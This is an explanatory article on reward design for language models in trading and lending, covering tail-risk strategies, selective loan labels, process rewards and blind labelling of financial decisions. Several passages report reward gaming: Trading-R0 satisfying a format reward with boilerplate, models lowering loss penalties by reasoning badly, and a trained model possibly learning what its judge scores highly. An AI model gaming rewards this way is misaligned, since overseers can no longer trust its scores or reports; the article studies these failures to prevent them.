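|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return above cash | +0.5% | −0.1% |
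| Yearly Sharpe ratio | No upper limit | −0.06 |
| Value-at-risk (95%) | No loss | No loss |
| Expected shortfall (worst 5%) | No loss | 11.6% loss |
| Manipulation-proof measure (A = 3) | +6.0% | −25% |

Value-at-risk misses the crash even when calculated from the true odds, because the crash's probability is below the measure's cutoff. Expected shortfall and drawdown penalties account for the crash only if the data include it. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM trading, adds that all three methods assume stable returns and known correlations.

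A limit on expected shortfall can also fail when the odds are known. Suppose a trade costs nothing to enter, gains $1 with 99% probability and loses $4 otherwise. Its average result in the worst 5% of cases is zero, so its expected shortfall is zero. A trader could make the trade a million times larger, risking $4 million, and its expected shortfall would still be zero. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) proves that when the market offers such trades, these limits fail to restrain traders who care less and less about each additional dollar of loss. A capped penalty would give a model a similar incentive. However, the trade in this example is extremely favourable, and real trades like it may be rare.

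### Simulated crashes, limits and full payoffs

A developer can simulate a crash instead of waiting for a real one. If a developer had recalculated the value of Lo's first trade assuming a 20% fall in the index, they would have seen on the first day that the fund could be wiped out.

A developer should vary the depth of the crash, though, because a test at only one depth can miss the risk. Goetzmann and colleagues describe a Dallas hedge fund, Integral Investment Management, that reportedly told investors they could lose money only if the underlying shares fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million with the fund. A test that considered only the options' value at expiry after a 20% fall would have shown no loss.

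The simulation should also let the model keep trading. Lo describes a second imaginary fund that holds shares and cash but no options, and buys more of a stock as its price falls. When one stock fell from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund increased its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. This trading rule reproduces the risk of selling a put, but a test that assumed the fund still held 5,850 shares would miss most of the loss.

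Past crashes may understate how severe future ones could be if many models trade in the same way. In a simulated market in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a crash the size of the one in 2010 reached 17.3% when 400 agents made a decision every 240 seconds. It reached 35.9% when they decided every 60 seconds, because they sold sooner.

Position limits reduce the loss from a crash but don't correct the reward. If a portfolio can hold at most 10% in the 0.5%-a-month strategy, a crash costs it 6% instead of 60%. But a model rewarded on months without a crash would still learn to invest the full 10%. A portfolio split equally among ten such strategies would lose 60% if they all crashed together, so the limit should apply to the portfolio's total loss in a crash.

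Luo and colleagues recommend enforcing loss limits outside the model, because they think prompts alone can't prevent tail-risk strategies. One of their tests, with three models trading same-day options, offers some support. Removing the task rules from the prompt raised the average maximum drawdown only from 4.4% to 4.5%. Removing information about the model's own portfolio raised it to 12.4%, so a model also needs to be told what it already holds.

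The most direct remedy is to reward the probability-weighted average of all possible payoffs, using the probabilities on the day of the decision, so that the actual result has no effect on the reward. For the 0.5%-a-month strategy, which has only two possible payoffs, this average is −0.1%. But the average depends on the estimated chance of a crash, and a developer who put that chance at 0.5% instead of 1% would reward the strategy.

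Applying the manipulation-proof formula to the full set of payoffs makes the ranking less sensitive to that estimate. With A = 3, the strategy ranks below cash whenever the monthly chance of a crash is above about 0.19%, so the developer could underestimate the true 1% risk by a factor of five and still rank the strategy correctly. However, the strategy also ranks below cash at 0.5%, when it makes money on average. That is reasonable for an investor staking everything, but with only 5% of the portfolio at stake, the formula gives a slightly positive score. The developer should therefore apply it to the whole portfolio, not to each position separately.

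## Loan decisions and results that are never seen

Shares have a price every trading day, so a developer can work out what a recommendation to buy would have earned even if nobody followed it. Loans provide much less information. The result can take years to arrive, and most borrowers repay without incident, so nobody has a reason to reopen their files. If the bank refuses an applicant, there is no repayment record to judge the decision by.

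### Which decisions have a result

Because of these selective labels, only two of the four possibilities for the $100,000 loan can be graded:

| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Bank approves | Earns $12,000 (**can be graded**) | Loses $60,000 (**can be graded**) |
| Bank refuses | Misses $12,000 (no record) | Avoids losing $60,000 (no record) |

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that tests on a bank's existing data measure a model's error only among the people the bank approved.

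When a developer trains a model on old loan files, the bank's original decision determines whether the developer can grade the model's answer. If the bank approved the loan, the developer knows how it turned out and can grade either "approve" or "refuse". If the bank refused the loan, the developer can't grade either answer because there is no result to check it against.

Applicants whose loan results are never seen can be very different from the others. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied small loans in Spain from the lender Monedo, which had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the applicants Monedo had selected in the usual way. Monedo normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so these figures imply that very roughly 16% to 27% of those it refused would have repaid.

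### How visible defaults favour refusal

Suppose 1,000 firms apply for the $100,000 loan. The default risk is 2% for 400 of them, 10% for another 400 and 25% for the remaining 200. The table shows the average results of four approval rules.

| Firms approved | Defaults | Profit | Good borrowers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | 902 |
| 2% risks only | 8 | $4.2 million | 510 |
| 2% and 10% risks | 48 | $6.1 million | 150 |
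| All | 98 | $4.9 million | 0 |

The third rule is the most profitable, but it produces six times as many defaults as the second. A bank that judges its officers by their defaults would prefer the second rule and earn $1.9 million less. It would also turn away 360 more good borrowers, and none of those rejections would appear as errors on anyone's record.

Raters' scores can have the same effect. Suppose approving a loan with a 10% risk of default deserves 6.8 out of 10 and refusing it deserves 6.5. If raters keep the score at 6.8 after a repayment but subtract four points after a default, approvals average 6.4, and a model trained on these scores learns to refuse. In the earlier example, raters also added a point for each repayment, which pushed the model toward approving.

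A reward in dollars corrects the balance between approving and refusing loans, because approving a loan with a 10% risk of default earns $4,800 on average and refusing it earns nothing. But the developer can calculate that reward only for firms the bank approved, so the model gets no direct evidence about firms the bank refused.

### Loans that fail after the window closes

A short outcome window makes some bad loans look good. Suppose one firm wants to repay in monthly instalments and another wants to repay everything at the end of the third year. The second firm has little to pay at first, so any trouble is likely to appear late. A developer who counts every loan that survives twelve months as repaid would get these figures:

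| | Default risk in first year | Default risk later | True expected profit | Expected profit after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly instalments | 8% | 2% | $4,800 | $6,240 |
| One payment at the end | 4% | 16% | −$2,400 | $9,120 |

The window reverses the ranking, so training would favour the loan that loses money. This leniency doesn't cancel the bias towards refusal, because the two errors affect different loans. A model penalised for each first-year default would avoid the instalment loan more strongly than the other, because the instalment loan has twice as many early defaults.

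Waiting three years would fix the ranking, but by then the bank's applicants and the economy may have changed.

### An experiment with loan officers

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested how paying loan officers by results changes their lending decisions. They recruited just over 200 loan officers from Indian banks, with a median of ten years' experience, and had them assess real applications for small business loans. The officers saw only what the original lender had known when the firm applied. Each session had six files: four loans that had performed well, one that had defaulted and one application that the lender had refused.

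The researchers randomly assigned the officers to different pay schemes. The baseline paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for any refusal. The penalty scheme paid 50 rupees for approving a loan that performed, deducted 100 for approving one that defaulted, and paid nothing for a refusal. The volume scheme paid 20 rupees for every approval.

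| | Baseline | Penalty | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Good loans approved | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| Defaulting loans refused | 28% | 39% | 19% |
| Correct decisions overall | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Average profit per approved loan | $693 | $801 | $648 |

After adjusting for differences between sessions and officers, Cole and colleagues estimated that the penalty scheme raised profit by $149 to $176 per approved loan. It made officers 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that would default, but had little effect on approvals of good loans. Comparing decisions by the same officers on the same loans reduced the estimated effect on bad loans to 6 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Officers under this scheme also read about 0.4 more sections of each file, compared with an average of about five, so the penalty seems to have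 made them more careful, not just more reluctant to lend.

The evidence on the volume scheme is less consistent. The scheme clearly increased approvals, by about 8 points, but its effect on profit per approved loan was close to zero in the main analysis. In sessions where officers had to pay to read most of the file, the scheme lowered profit per approved loan by $166.

The row for correct decisions may be the most useful to a developer, and it hardly differs between the schemes. An officer who approved all six files without reading them would have scored 67%, better than any of the three groups. A reward of one point per correct decision would therefore have favoured approving every file. Refusing the sixth file also counted as correct, though nobody knows whether that applicant would have repaid.

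The size of the penalty also matters. An officer who cared only about expected pay would approve loans with a default risk of up to 50% under the baseline scheme and up to 33% under the penalty scheme. To match the 16.7% break-even point of the $100,000 loan, a scheme that pays 50 rupees for a repayment would have to deduct 250 for a default. Even with the 100-rupee penalty, officers approved 61% of the loans that defaulted, probably because many of those defaults were hard to predict from the file.

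When officers were paid 90 days later, the penalty scheme no longer affected how much they spent on information. A delay would not weaken a model's reward in the same way, because a model in training doesn't become impatient. Officers under the volume scheme also rated applicants as slightly safer, by about 0.15 standard deviations, even though the ratings didn't affect their pay. This effect disappeared in the stricter comparison, but it is a reason to check whether a model rewarded for approvals starts to give lower risk estimates.

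Some files had only nine months of repayment history, a short outcome window for loans with a median term of three years. Cole and colleagues defend the window by reporting that more than 90% of defaults came in the first five months. If that figure comes from the same records, it can't include defaults that occurred after the records ended.

### Estimating the missing results

**Reject inference** fills in refused applicants' missing results with estimates. One version, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls reject inference by extrapolation, trains a model on approved applicants and treats its predictions for refused applicants as their actual results. This assumes that two applicants with the same recorded details have the same risk even if the bank approved one and refused the other. The assumption fails if an officer refused the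 second applicant after an alarming phone call that isn't in the file.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible answers when the decision maker knew more than the data include. That range can be very wide. If a bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 default, the default rate could have been anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5% if it had approved all 1,000. A single estimate requires assuming that the data include everything relevant the decision maker knew and that every type of applicant had some chance of approval.

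Kozodoi and colleagues used Monedo's randomly approved loans to test several versions of reject inference. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one. A model trained only on approved applicants scored 0.798. Labelling every refused applicant as bad lowered the score to 0.668. Their own method, which labels only some refused applicants and leaves out those who differ most from approved borrowers, scored 0.817.

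That is a modest gain, and it came from a lender that had automated its approvals, so there was probably little hidden information. In a simulation where people overrode more than 20% of the automated decisions, an older method designed for hidden information did better.

Estimated results were more useful for testing a model than for training it. The researchers gave each refused applicant a random result based on an estimated default risk, calculated the model's accuracy, and repeated this many times. Averaging the accuracy calculations reduced the typical error in estimating AUC, a measure of accuracy, from 0.123 to 0.011. The researchers calculated that better testing could add up to 5.7 cents of profit per dollar lent, compared with 2.1 cents for better training.

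Reject inference requires no new loans, but the bank has to keep personal data on people it refused. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) adds that the bank needs the same applicant details it used for the original decision, and that some lenders can't realistically buy extra data from credit bureaus.

**Random approval** provides real results instead of estimates, but it assumes that the sample is random and that future applicants will resemble it. Approving 200 firms with a 25% risk of default would cost the bank in the example about $1.2 million, and the bank could then estimate their default rate only to within about 6 percentage points. The cost is much lower for small consumer loans. A lender would lose about $20,000 on 200 loans with a 75% default rate, given the average loan of $375 that Kozodoi and colleagues assumed, 17.33% interest and half the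 money recovered after a default. Some borrowers would also be left with debts they can't pay, which is a reason to keep the sample small and exclude the riskiest cases.

**Comparing strict and lenient lenders** can show how often some rejected applicants would have defaulted, without making new loans. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two officers. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 24 default, and the lenient one approves 800, of whom 64 default. The extra 200 approvals bring 40 extra defaults, which suggests a 20% default rate for applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve.

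This calculation assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. The margin of error here is about 9 percentage points, too wide to tell whether these applicants are above or below the 16.7% break-even point, so the method needs a lot of data. It gives an average for borderline applicants, so it can't label individual files or tell us about people both officers would refuse. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) lists related methods among the usual responses to selective labels, along with using a substitute result. For a refused applicant, that could be repayment of a loan from another bank.

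Experts can label loan applications that no lender would approve. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose filling in some of the missing data with cases on which experts consistently agree. This assumes that the experts agree because they are right, not because they share a mistaken belief. The main resource needed is the experts' time.

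Nobody knows how refused loans would have turned out, so experts who review the files can't show the hindsight bias that affects reviews after a default. The bank should still hide its original refusal from them, since that could also influence their judgment. It could then check their assessments against a small random sample of approvals.

### Language models trained on credit files

Some developers avoid the need for the missing results by training a model to match the lender's decision. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) did this in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and American mortgage applications from 2024. The model wrote an explanation and then a decision. In the main stage of reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 if the decision matched the lender's and 0 if it didn't.

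The trained model matched the lender's decision in 84.5% of test cases, compared with 62.7% before training and 63.9% for GPT-5. Lenders had approved about 75% of the applications, so a model that approved every application would have scored about 75% if the test cases had the same mix.

This label, the lender's decision, exists for refused applicants as well as approved ones, and a later default can't change it. But the model is rewarded for copying lenders even when they refused someone who would have repaid. The reward also treats a wrong approval and a wrong refusal as equally bad. Three experienced loan professionals preferred the trained model's explanations to the original model's, but Cheng and colleagues did not use repayment to train the model or to judge its decisions.

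Other researchers use the loan's result as the label. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) tests predictions of whether borrowers from LendingClub, an American online lender, repaid in full or had their loans written off. One prompt includes a conventional statistical model's prediction and an instruction to imagine four credit experts working together. Adding that prediction made the language model more accurate, but without it the language model contributed little that the conventional model had missed. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) also uses default as the label, and compares predictions based on text written by people with predictions based on text refined by an AI model.

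These labels test whether a model can predict default, which is only part of judging an approval. High accuracy on LendingClub's borrowers would also not show how well a model could assess the applicants LendingClub rejected.

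## Rewards that combine returns with a check on the reasoning

A share pick that gains 10% may rest on careful analysis or on an invented fact, and a reward based only on the return is the same in both cases. Some developers therefore reward the reasoning as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes an outcome reward, which scores the final answer, from a process reward, which scores the steps leading to it. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step caused a success or failure. Process rewards give more detailed feedback, but they are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier for a model to exploit.

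### Training on realised returns

*Trading-R1* describes two attempts to train a model on market results. The excess-return formula described earlier comes from the first, Trading-R0, which combined it with a format reward. The format reward gave points for features such as section counts, bullet points and quotation marks. Training was unstable, and the model learned to satisfy the format reward with boilerplate, sometimes producing perfectly formatted answers with no meaningful analysis.

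The researchers trained the final model by rewarding layout first, then evidence, then the decision. The decision reward compares the model's recommendation with a label calculated from the share's price changes over 3, 7 and 15 days, adjusted for volatility. The highest 15% of results count as "strong buy", the next 32% as "buy", then 38% as "hold", 12% as "sell" and 3% as "strong sell". An exact match earns 1 point, and the right direction at the wrong strength earns 0.75. A "strong buy" on a share labelled "strong sell" loses 2.25 points.

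The mix of labels favours buying. With this mix, a model with no information about the companies would lose an average of 0.055 points by always answering "buy", 0.33 by always answering "hold" and 0.92 by always answering "sell". The researchers chose the mix because the share prices of large American companies have tended to rise, and they acknowledge that their model is biased towards buying.

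The reported training set of about 100,000 examples contains roughly 20 versions of each company-day. Fourteen shares and funds over 354 trading days give 4,956 company-days, and the overlapping windows leave far fewer independent results. The text says that the price changes used for the labels come after the decision, but the printed algorithm appears to compare the current price with an earlier one. If the researchers used the algorithm as printed, the model could have worked out much of the label from the price history in its prompt.

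The evidence reward is a limited process reward. Each bullet point earns up to 0.40 for an opinion of 15 to 90 words with a citation, 0.35 for a quotation and 0.25 for naming a source. The formula doesn't check whether the quotation is accurate or supports the opinion. In a sample memo on Microsoft, the model quotes earnings of $9 a share and concludes that the $424 shares cost about 47 times yearly earnings. This bullet point would get full marks even though the model's own notes list one quarter's earnings as $3.21 a share, or about $12.84 a year, which would make the ratio about 33.

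In a test on five shares and one fund from June to August 2024, the final model had the highest return of any model on three of the six, including 8.08% on Nvidia. The researchers say they excluded those months from training, but the training data ran from January 2024 to May 2025, so the model may have learned from news published after the test period.

### Checking the reasoning against the evidence

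Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Chinese market news from July 2024 to June 2025. They paired each day's news with 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends or for distressed companies with new managers.

The input averaged about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is long enough for an LLM judge to overlook important passages. A program therefore finds the passages that mention each company the model picked. An embedding model, which compares texts by meaning, then keeps those closest to the model's answer. This reduces the judge's reading to about 10,000 tokens and halves the evaluation time. The reasoning score, s, is the average of the judge's three consistency ratings and ranges from 0 to 1. When the judge read the full text, the trained model earned 26.5% in the Chinese test instead of 37.8%, and its reasoning score was 0.81 rather than 0.97.

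Selecting passages by their similarity to the answer can leave out evidence against it. If the model cites a company's record orders as a strength, the program will probably retrieve the passages about orders and could miss one about a lawsuit. The judge would then find the answer consistent with the evidence because it never saw the passage about the lawsuit.

### Adding or multiplying

Sun and colleagues tested two ways to combine the score with r, the ten-day return above the market after trading costs. The additive reward is

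r + 2s

and the multiplicative reward is

r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive, and r × (2 − s) if r is zero or negative.

The second formula has two parts because if the reward were just the return multiplied by the reasoning score, the model could reduce the penalty for a loss by reasoning badly. On a 10% loss, perfect reasoning would earn −0.10 and worthless reasoning would earn 0. When the researchers tried simple multiplication, the average reasoning score was 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones.

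The model writes its reasoning before the result exists, so to reason less carefully on losing trades, it would have to detect signs in the news that a trade is likely to fail. Losing trades might also have had weaker evidence to begin with. But the score on losing trades stayed at 0.966 under the two-part formula, which suggests that the incentive caused most of the drop.

The table shows the reward for a 10% gain or loss, with returns written as fractions.

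| | Gain, perfect reasoning | Gain, worthless reasoning | Loss, perfect reasoning | Loss, worthless reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return only | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Return × score | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Multiplicative reward | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Additive reward | +2.10 | +0.10 | +1.90 | −0.10 |

Under the multiplicative reward, better reasoning always raises the reward, but luck still determines whether it is positive or negative. A 10% gain with worthless reasoning gets a reward of +0.05, while a 10% loss with perfect reasoning gets −0.10. Changing a 10% loss to a 10% gain adds 0.25 whatever the reasoning score, while improving the reasoning from worthless to perfect adds only 0.10. If the reward is the return alone, the same change from loss to gain adds 0.20, so the multiplicative reward is more sensitive to the result.

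Training compares eight answers to the same prompt. This limits outcome bias when all eight pick the same shares, because they have the same return and are ranked only on their reasoning. When the picks differ, any answer that made money still ranks above any answer that lost money.

The additive reward depends heavily on the unit of r, which Sun and colleagues don't give. If a 10% return is written as 0.10, reasoning dominates, as in the table, and a well-argued loss earns a much higher reward than a badly argued gain. If it is written as 10, the four rewards become 12, 10, −8 and −10, and the return dominates. The researchers say only that they chose the coefficient of 2 to balance the two parts.

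One argument for the multiplicative reward is that it reduces noise because a lucky pick will have poor reasoning. At a reasoning score of 0, a gain counts half as much, which cuts the variance of its reward by 75%. But a well-argued pick can also be lucky, and at a score of 1 its gain counts one and a half times as much, which multiplies the variance by 2.25. The formula scales the justified and lucky parts of a return by the same factor, so it helps only if answers with high reasoning scores contain better picks.

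It can also encourage risk. Above a score of 0.75, gains have a larger multiplier than losses. At 0.974, the trained model's average score in China, the multipliers are 1.474 and 1.026. A share that is equally likely to beat the market by 10% or trail it by 10% then earns an average reward of about +0.022, although its expected excess return is zero. The comparison within groups removes much of this advantage, but not for tail risk. Consider the earlier strategy that gains 0.5% in 99% of months and loses 60% in the rest. If its memo scored 0.974, its average reward would be

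0.99 × 0.5% × 1.474 − 0.01 × 60% × 1.026 ≈ +0.11%

even though the strategy loses about 0.1% a month on average.

### Results in China and America

Sun and colleagues trained the models only on Chinese data, then tested them on Chinese and American shares from July to October 2025. The American test measures how well the training carried over to another market.

| | Return, China | Sharpe ratio, China | Reasoning score, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US |
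|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.91% | 3.31 | – | – | 10.43% | – |
| Untrained model | 32.60% | 2.79 | 0.897 | 0.019 | 16.90% | 0.774 |
| Return only | 37.62% | 3.03 | 0.437 | 0.225 | 12.63% | 0.659 |
| Additive reward | 39.38% | 3.07 | 0.956 | 0.004 | 11.40% | 0.758 |
| Multiplicative reward | 37.76% | 3.04 | 0.974 | 0.001 | 15.34% | 0.777 |

The clearest finding is that training on returns alone damaged the model's reasoning. In China, the reasoning score fell from 0.897 to 0.437 and the hallucination rate rose from 0.019 to 0.225. A hallucination is a claim that a model makes up, but the paper doesn't explain how the rate was calculated. The model earned more than before, while its explanations became much less consistent with the news. Both combined rewards prevented the damage to reasoning.

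The combined rewards did much less for returns. In China, the model trained with the multiplicative reward earned almost the same return as the one trained with the return-only reward. In America, it earned 2.7 percentage points more, but if the reported standard deviations describe the five training runs, that gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. The untrained model earned 16.90% in America, more than any of the trained models, though its lead over the multiplicative-reward model is also within the noise. The two models' American reasoning scores were practically the same too, so the large improvement in China hardly carried over.

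More runs wouldn't resolve this, because they would all use the same four months of prices, which contain only about eight separate ten-day periods. The Chinese index had a higher Sharpe ratio than every model tested, so the models' larger returns didn't make up for their higher volatility. The maximum drawdown in China also grew, from 9.8% for the untrained model to 12.0% for the model trained with the multiplicative reward. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method over a full market cycle.

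Returns over such short periods are a poor test of whether better reasoning makes money. *The Price of Thought* (2026) compared trading by two models with and without a low level of extra reasoning, across three kinds of information. All six comparisons were inconclusive, and even the largest estimated gain had a confidence interval that reached well below zero. The experiment varied the amount of reasoning, not its quality, but returns would be just as noisy in a test of quality.

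The reasoning scores have a different weakness. Sun and colleagues name only one judge, Doubao-seed-1.8, which supplied the training scores. They mention no separate judge for the test, so Doubao probably scored that too. If so, part of the rise to 0.974 may have come from the trained model learning what this judge scores highly. The researchers stopped training at a preset point and say that longer training might have taught the model to get around the check.

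Some of the other scores are also hard to explain. On the Chinese test, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.897, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.543 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.575. Those models are much larger, and their reasoning seems unlikely to have been so much worse. The score may partly reflect an answer's length or style. A different judge, or people, could score a sample of the answers to help show whether it does.

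The three ratings measure whether the evidence, the reasoning and the decision agree. They don't measure how much the investor could lose or whether the price already reflects any good news, so even a perfect judge could give a bad decision a high score.

An answer printed in the paper shows the difference. The prompt specified distressed companies with new managers and falling debts. The model wrote repeatedly that none of these things were in the news, then recommended five companies with good results or forecasts, including a food company whose earnings per share had risen 570%. That figure was in the news and is a reason to buy, so the decision is partly consistent with the facts. But the model had no evidence that any of the companies fitted the strategy, and its answer left out what the investor might lose.

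### Other process rewards in finance

Later work on trading has not necessarily given reasoning more protection from luck. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Janus-Q*, trained a model to predict how Chinese shares would react to news. Their reward has this structure:

direction score + gate × (event type + profit + size of move + process)

The gate is 0 if the predicted direction is the opposite of the actual one, and 1 otherwise. A sensible but unlucky forecast therefore loses all credit for its reasoning. Even without the gate, the process part of the reward would do little to protect such a forecast, because it checks only whether the required sections are present and whether the answer is too long or contains too much self-questioning.

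The event-type part is more useful as a check on understanding. Six finance professionals labelled each news story as one of ten types, and these labels don't depend on how the share price moved afterwards. Removing this part lowered the Sharpe ratio from 1.31 to 1.21 in a test of under three months. Li and colleagues did not report a test without the process part, so its effect is unknown.

Process rewards are easier to build for questions with known answers. For *Fin-PRM*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 3,000 worked answers to Chinese multiple-choice questions about finance. To rate a step, they had another model finish the answer from that point eight times and counted how often it reached the correct option. An LLM judge also rated the step's logic and compared the step with the correct answer and an expert's explanation. A model trained on examples selected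 with the reward model answered 58.2% of test questions correctly, compared with 57.1% when the examples were selected with a larger reward model designed for mathematics and 43.8% when they were selected at random.

If a developer applied this method to share picks, its ratings of reasoning steps would again depend on luck, because they would come from the share price. When a share has risen, every continuation that ends in "buy" would count as correct, so any step that makes "buy" more likely would get a high rating.

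*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) proposes a general method that could keep luck out of part of the reward. A program extracts individual claims from the model's reasoning and checks each one against known facts. It then adds a reward for correct claims to the reward for the final answer, and adjusts the weight of each type of claim as the model improves. For a loan memo, the program could check the stated debt, cash balance and missed payments against the file available when the decision was made. A later default wouldn't change whether those figures were right, but luck would still affect the reward for the final answer if that reward depended on repayment.

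## How to label financial decisions without showing the result

The most reliable way to keep a result from influencing a label is to get the label from someone who doesn't know the result. Deleting the repayment record isn't enough, because raters can also learn or guess the result from a note added to the file later, a familiar company name, or the way the bank chose the cases.

Searches have found no test of the whole procedure on loans or investments. The closest precedent comes from medicine. In *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery*, Bjellmo, Hjelle and colleagues (2019) compared 19 feet-first or bottom-first births in Norwegian hospitals after which the baby died with 29 after which it survived. Two outside obstetricians judged the care from written summaries that left out what had happened to the baby.

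### Fixing the decision date

Suppose the officer approves the $100,000 loan on March 3, the firm's largest customer cancels an order on March 10, and the bank pays out the money on March 14. If the decision date is March 3, the cancellation came later, so raters shouldn't see it. If the decision date is March 14, the cancellation is evidence the officer ignored.

The best cutoff for the file is usually the last moment when the bank could still have refused at little cost, because the bank was still deciding until then. The bank could also treat the approval and the payout as two decisions, each with its own file. An investment memo needs a time as well as a date, since a share price can move within minutes of an announcement.

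The bank should choose one rule for setting the date before looking at any results, and apply it to every loan. Otherwise, a reviewer who knows the results could pick March 14 for a loan that defaulted and March 3 for one that was repaid. This step is based only on reasoning.

### Building the file

The decision-time file should contain everything available on the chosen date, including pages the officer never read. Original documents are better than a summary, because whoever writes a summary must choose what to leave out. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes a medical committee that doesn't know which treatment a patient received but relies on a description by a researcher who does. The researcher may overstate or understate some details, which would bias the committee's judgment too. Bjellmo and colleagues had this problem, because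 the author who wrote the summaries had already read the full hospital records. A bank can avoid it by having someone who doesn't know the result assemble the file, or by using a program that copies only documents saved by the decision date.

A lending system may later replace the credit score in a borrower's file with the current one, or a sales figure with a corrected one. The bank should restore the original value from a backup. If it can't, it should remove that field from every file, because a blank only in the files of failed loans would reveal the result. A scan date two years after the approval or a folder named "legal" would also reveal it. Copying all the files into one standard layout removes many of these clues, but takes clerical time.

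**Names and dates.** A rater from another region learns very little from the name of a small private firm, so the bank loses almost nothing by removing it. The bank loses more when it anonymises a well-known company. In the credit-rating test by Wu and colleagues, when the model read the original transcripts, an increase of one standard deviation in its risk score was associated with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade. With anonymised transcripts, the figure was 4.7 or 4.9 points, depending on the method.

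Replacing names with codes also often fails to hide the company. GPT-4o-mini could still name it in 66.88% of the earnings call transcripts after a program had replaced names, numbers and dates. This fell to 9.04% with a method in which one model masks the text and another tries to identify the company and the date. If the second model succeeds, the first rewrites the recognisable phrases and the second tries again, for up to three rounds. In a seminar abstract posted by the Universidad de Chile, William Mullins reports that a similar method reduced identification to the level of chance in over 500,000 financial news articles. News articles are usually much shorter than earnings calls, so they probably contain fewer clues. Loan files can also be long, and a newer model might recognise companies that GPT-4o-mini missed.

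A reasonable compromise for loans is to remove the names of people and firms but keep the financial figures. To check how much useful information this removes, the bank can have raters score both the original and anonymised files for new loans, which have no results to leak. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the more the anonymised scores differed from the original ones, the less well they predicted downgrades. For famous companies, new cases are safer than anonymised old ones, especially if the rater is an LLM judge that may have memorised the result.

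In an experiment reported in CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), researchers described the same financial information to nine OpenAI models in positive or negative terms. The wording changed the models' evaluations, and defining this bias in the prompt did little to reduce it. Presenting both sides helped most. A file for an LLM judge should therefore state, for example, that 95 of 100 similar firms repaid and 5 defaulted, instead of giving only one of these numbers.

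### Choosing cases regardless of how they ended

Banks have the strongest reason to review loans that failed, but reviewers can't be blind to the results if they know that every loan in the set failed. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 physicians reviewed 319 case reports, all of which described poor outcomes. Removing the outcomes from the reports would not have hidden them from a physician who knew how the cases had been chosen.

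Choosing cases by their results also distorts the labels when raters suspect nothing. Suppose a bank has made 1,000 loans to firms with little cash:

| | Loans | Default risk | Defaults | Fair score for approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady orders | 800 | 5% | 40 | 8 |
| No steady orders | 200 | 25% | 50 | 3 |

The average fair score for all 1,000 approvals is 7.0. But if the bank sends raters only the 90 defaults, the average is

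(40 × 8 + 50 × 3) / 90 ≈ 5.2

because the riskier loans now make up more than half of the sample. A reward model that picks up on the low cash but misses the order book would learn to score such approvals at 5.2 instead of 7.0. The raters saw no results and scored every file correctly, yet the results still lowered the score. A reward model that used every relevant detail would avoid this error, but a developer can't count on having one.

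The simplest remedy is to sample at random from a list the bank made at the time of the decisions, such as the minutes of its credit committee. The sample should include refusals, which raters can score in the same way. A list compiled later may leave out closed accounts or favour investment memos that people remember because they were right.

A random sample may contain very few failures. The Norwegian birth register listed only 31 eligible deaths in 17 years, so Bjellmo and colleagues started with the deaths and matched each with two babies who survived, born at the same hospital around the same date and by the same type of delivery. A bank could similarly take all 90 defaults and a random tenth of the 910 repaid loans. In training, each sampled repaid loan should count ten times, which brings the average score back to about 7.0.

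If the sample has extra defaults, its default rate overstates the real risk. In the example's sample of 90 defaults and 90 repaid loans, about 35% of the loans to firms with steady orders are defaults, though the real risk was 5%. Raters should therefore estimate how many of 100 loans like the one shown would default, not whether this particular loan did.

### Writing the rubric

A rubric lists what raters should score and how much each part counts. Someone who has just studied the results shouldn't write it. A manager who has read ten files on defaulted loans might penalize low cash because those ten firms had little of it, and the results would then affect every label. The rubric can draw on default rates from hundreds of older loans, as long as those loans aren't among the cases to be labelled. This advice, too, is based only on reasoning.

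Published credit-rating methods are a good starting point for the criteria. Wu and colleagues had a model score each transcript on ten factors from S&P's method, covering business risk, financial risk and adjustments to the rating. The model also had to copy out the exact passage that supported each score. If loan raters also copy out their evidence, a second person can check that it was in the file and existed on the decision date. The S&P factors describe the borrower, so the rubric also needs criteria for how the officer handled the evidence.

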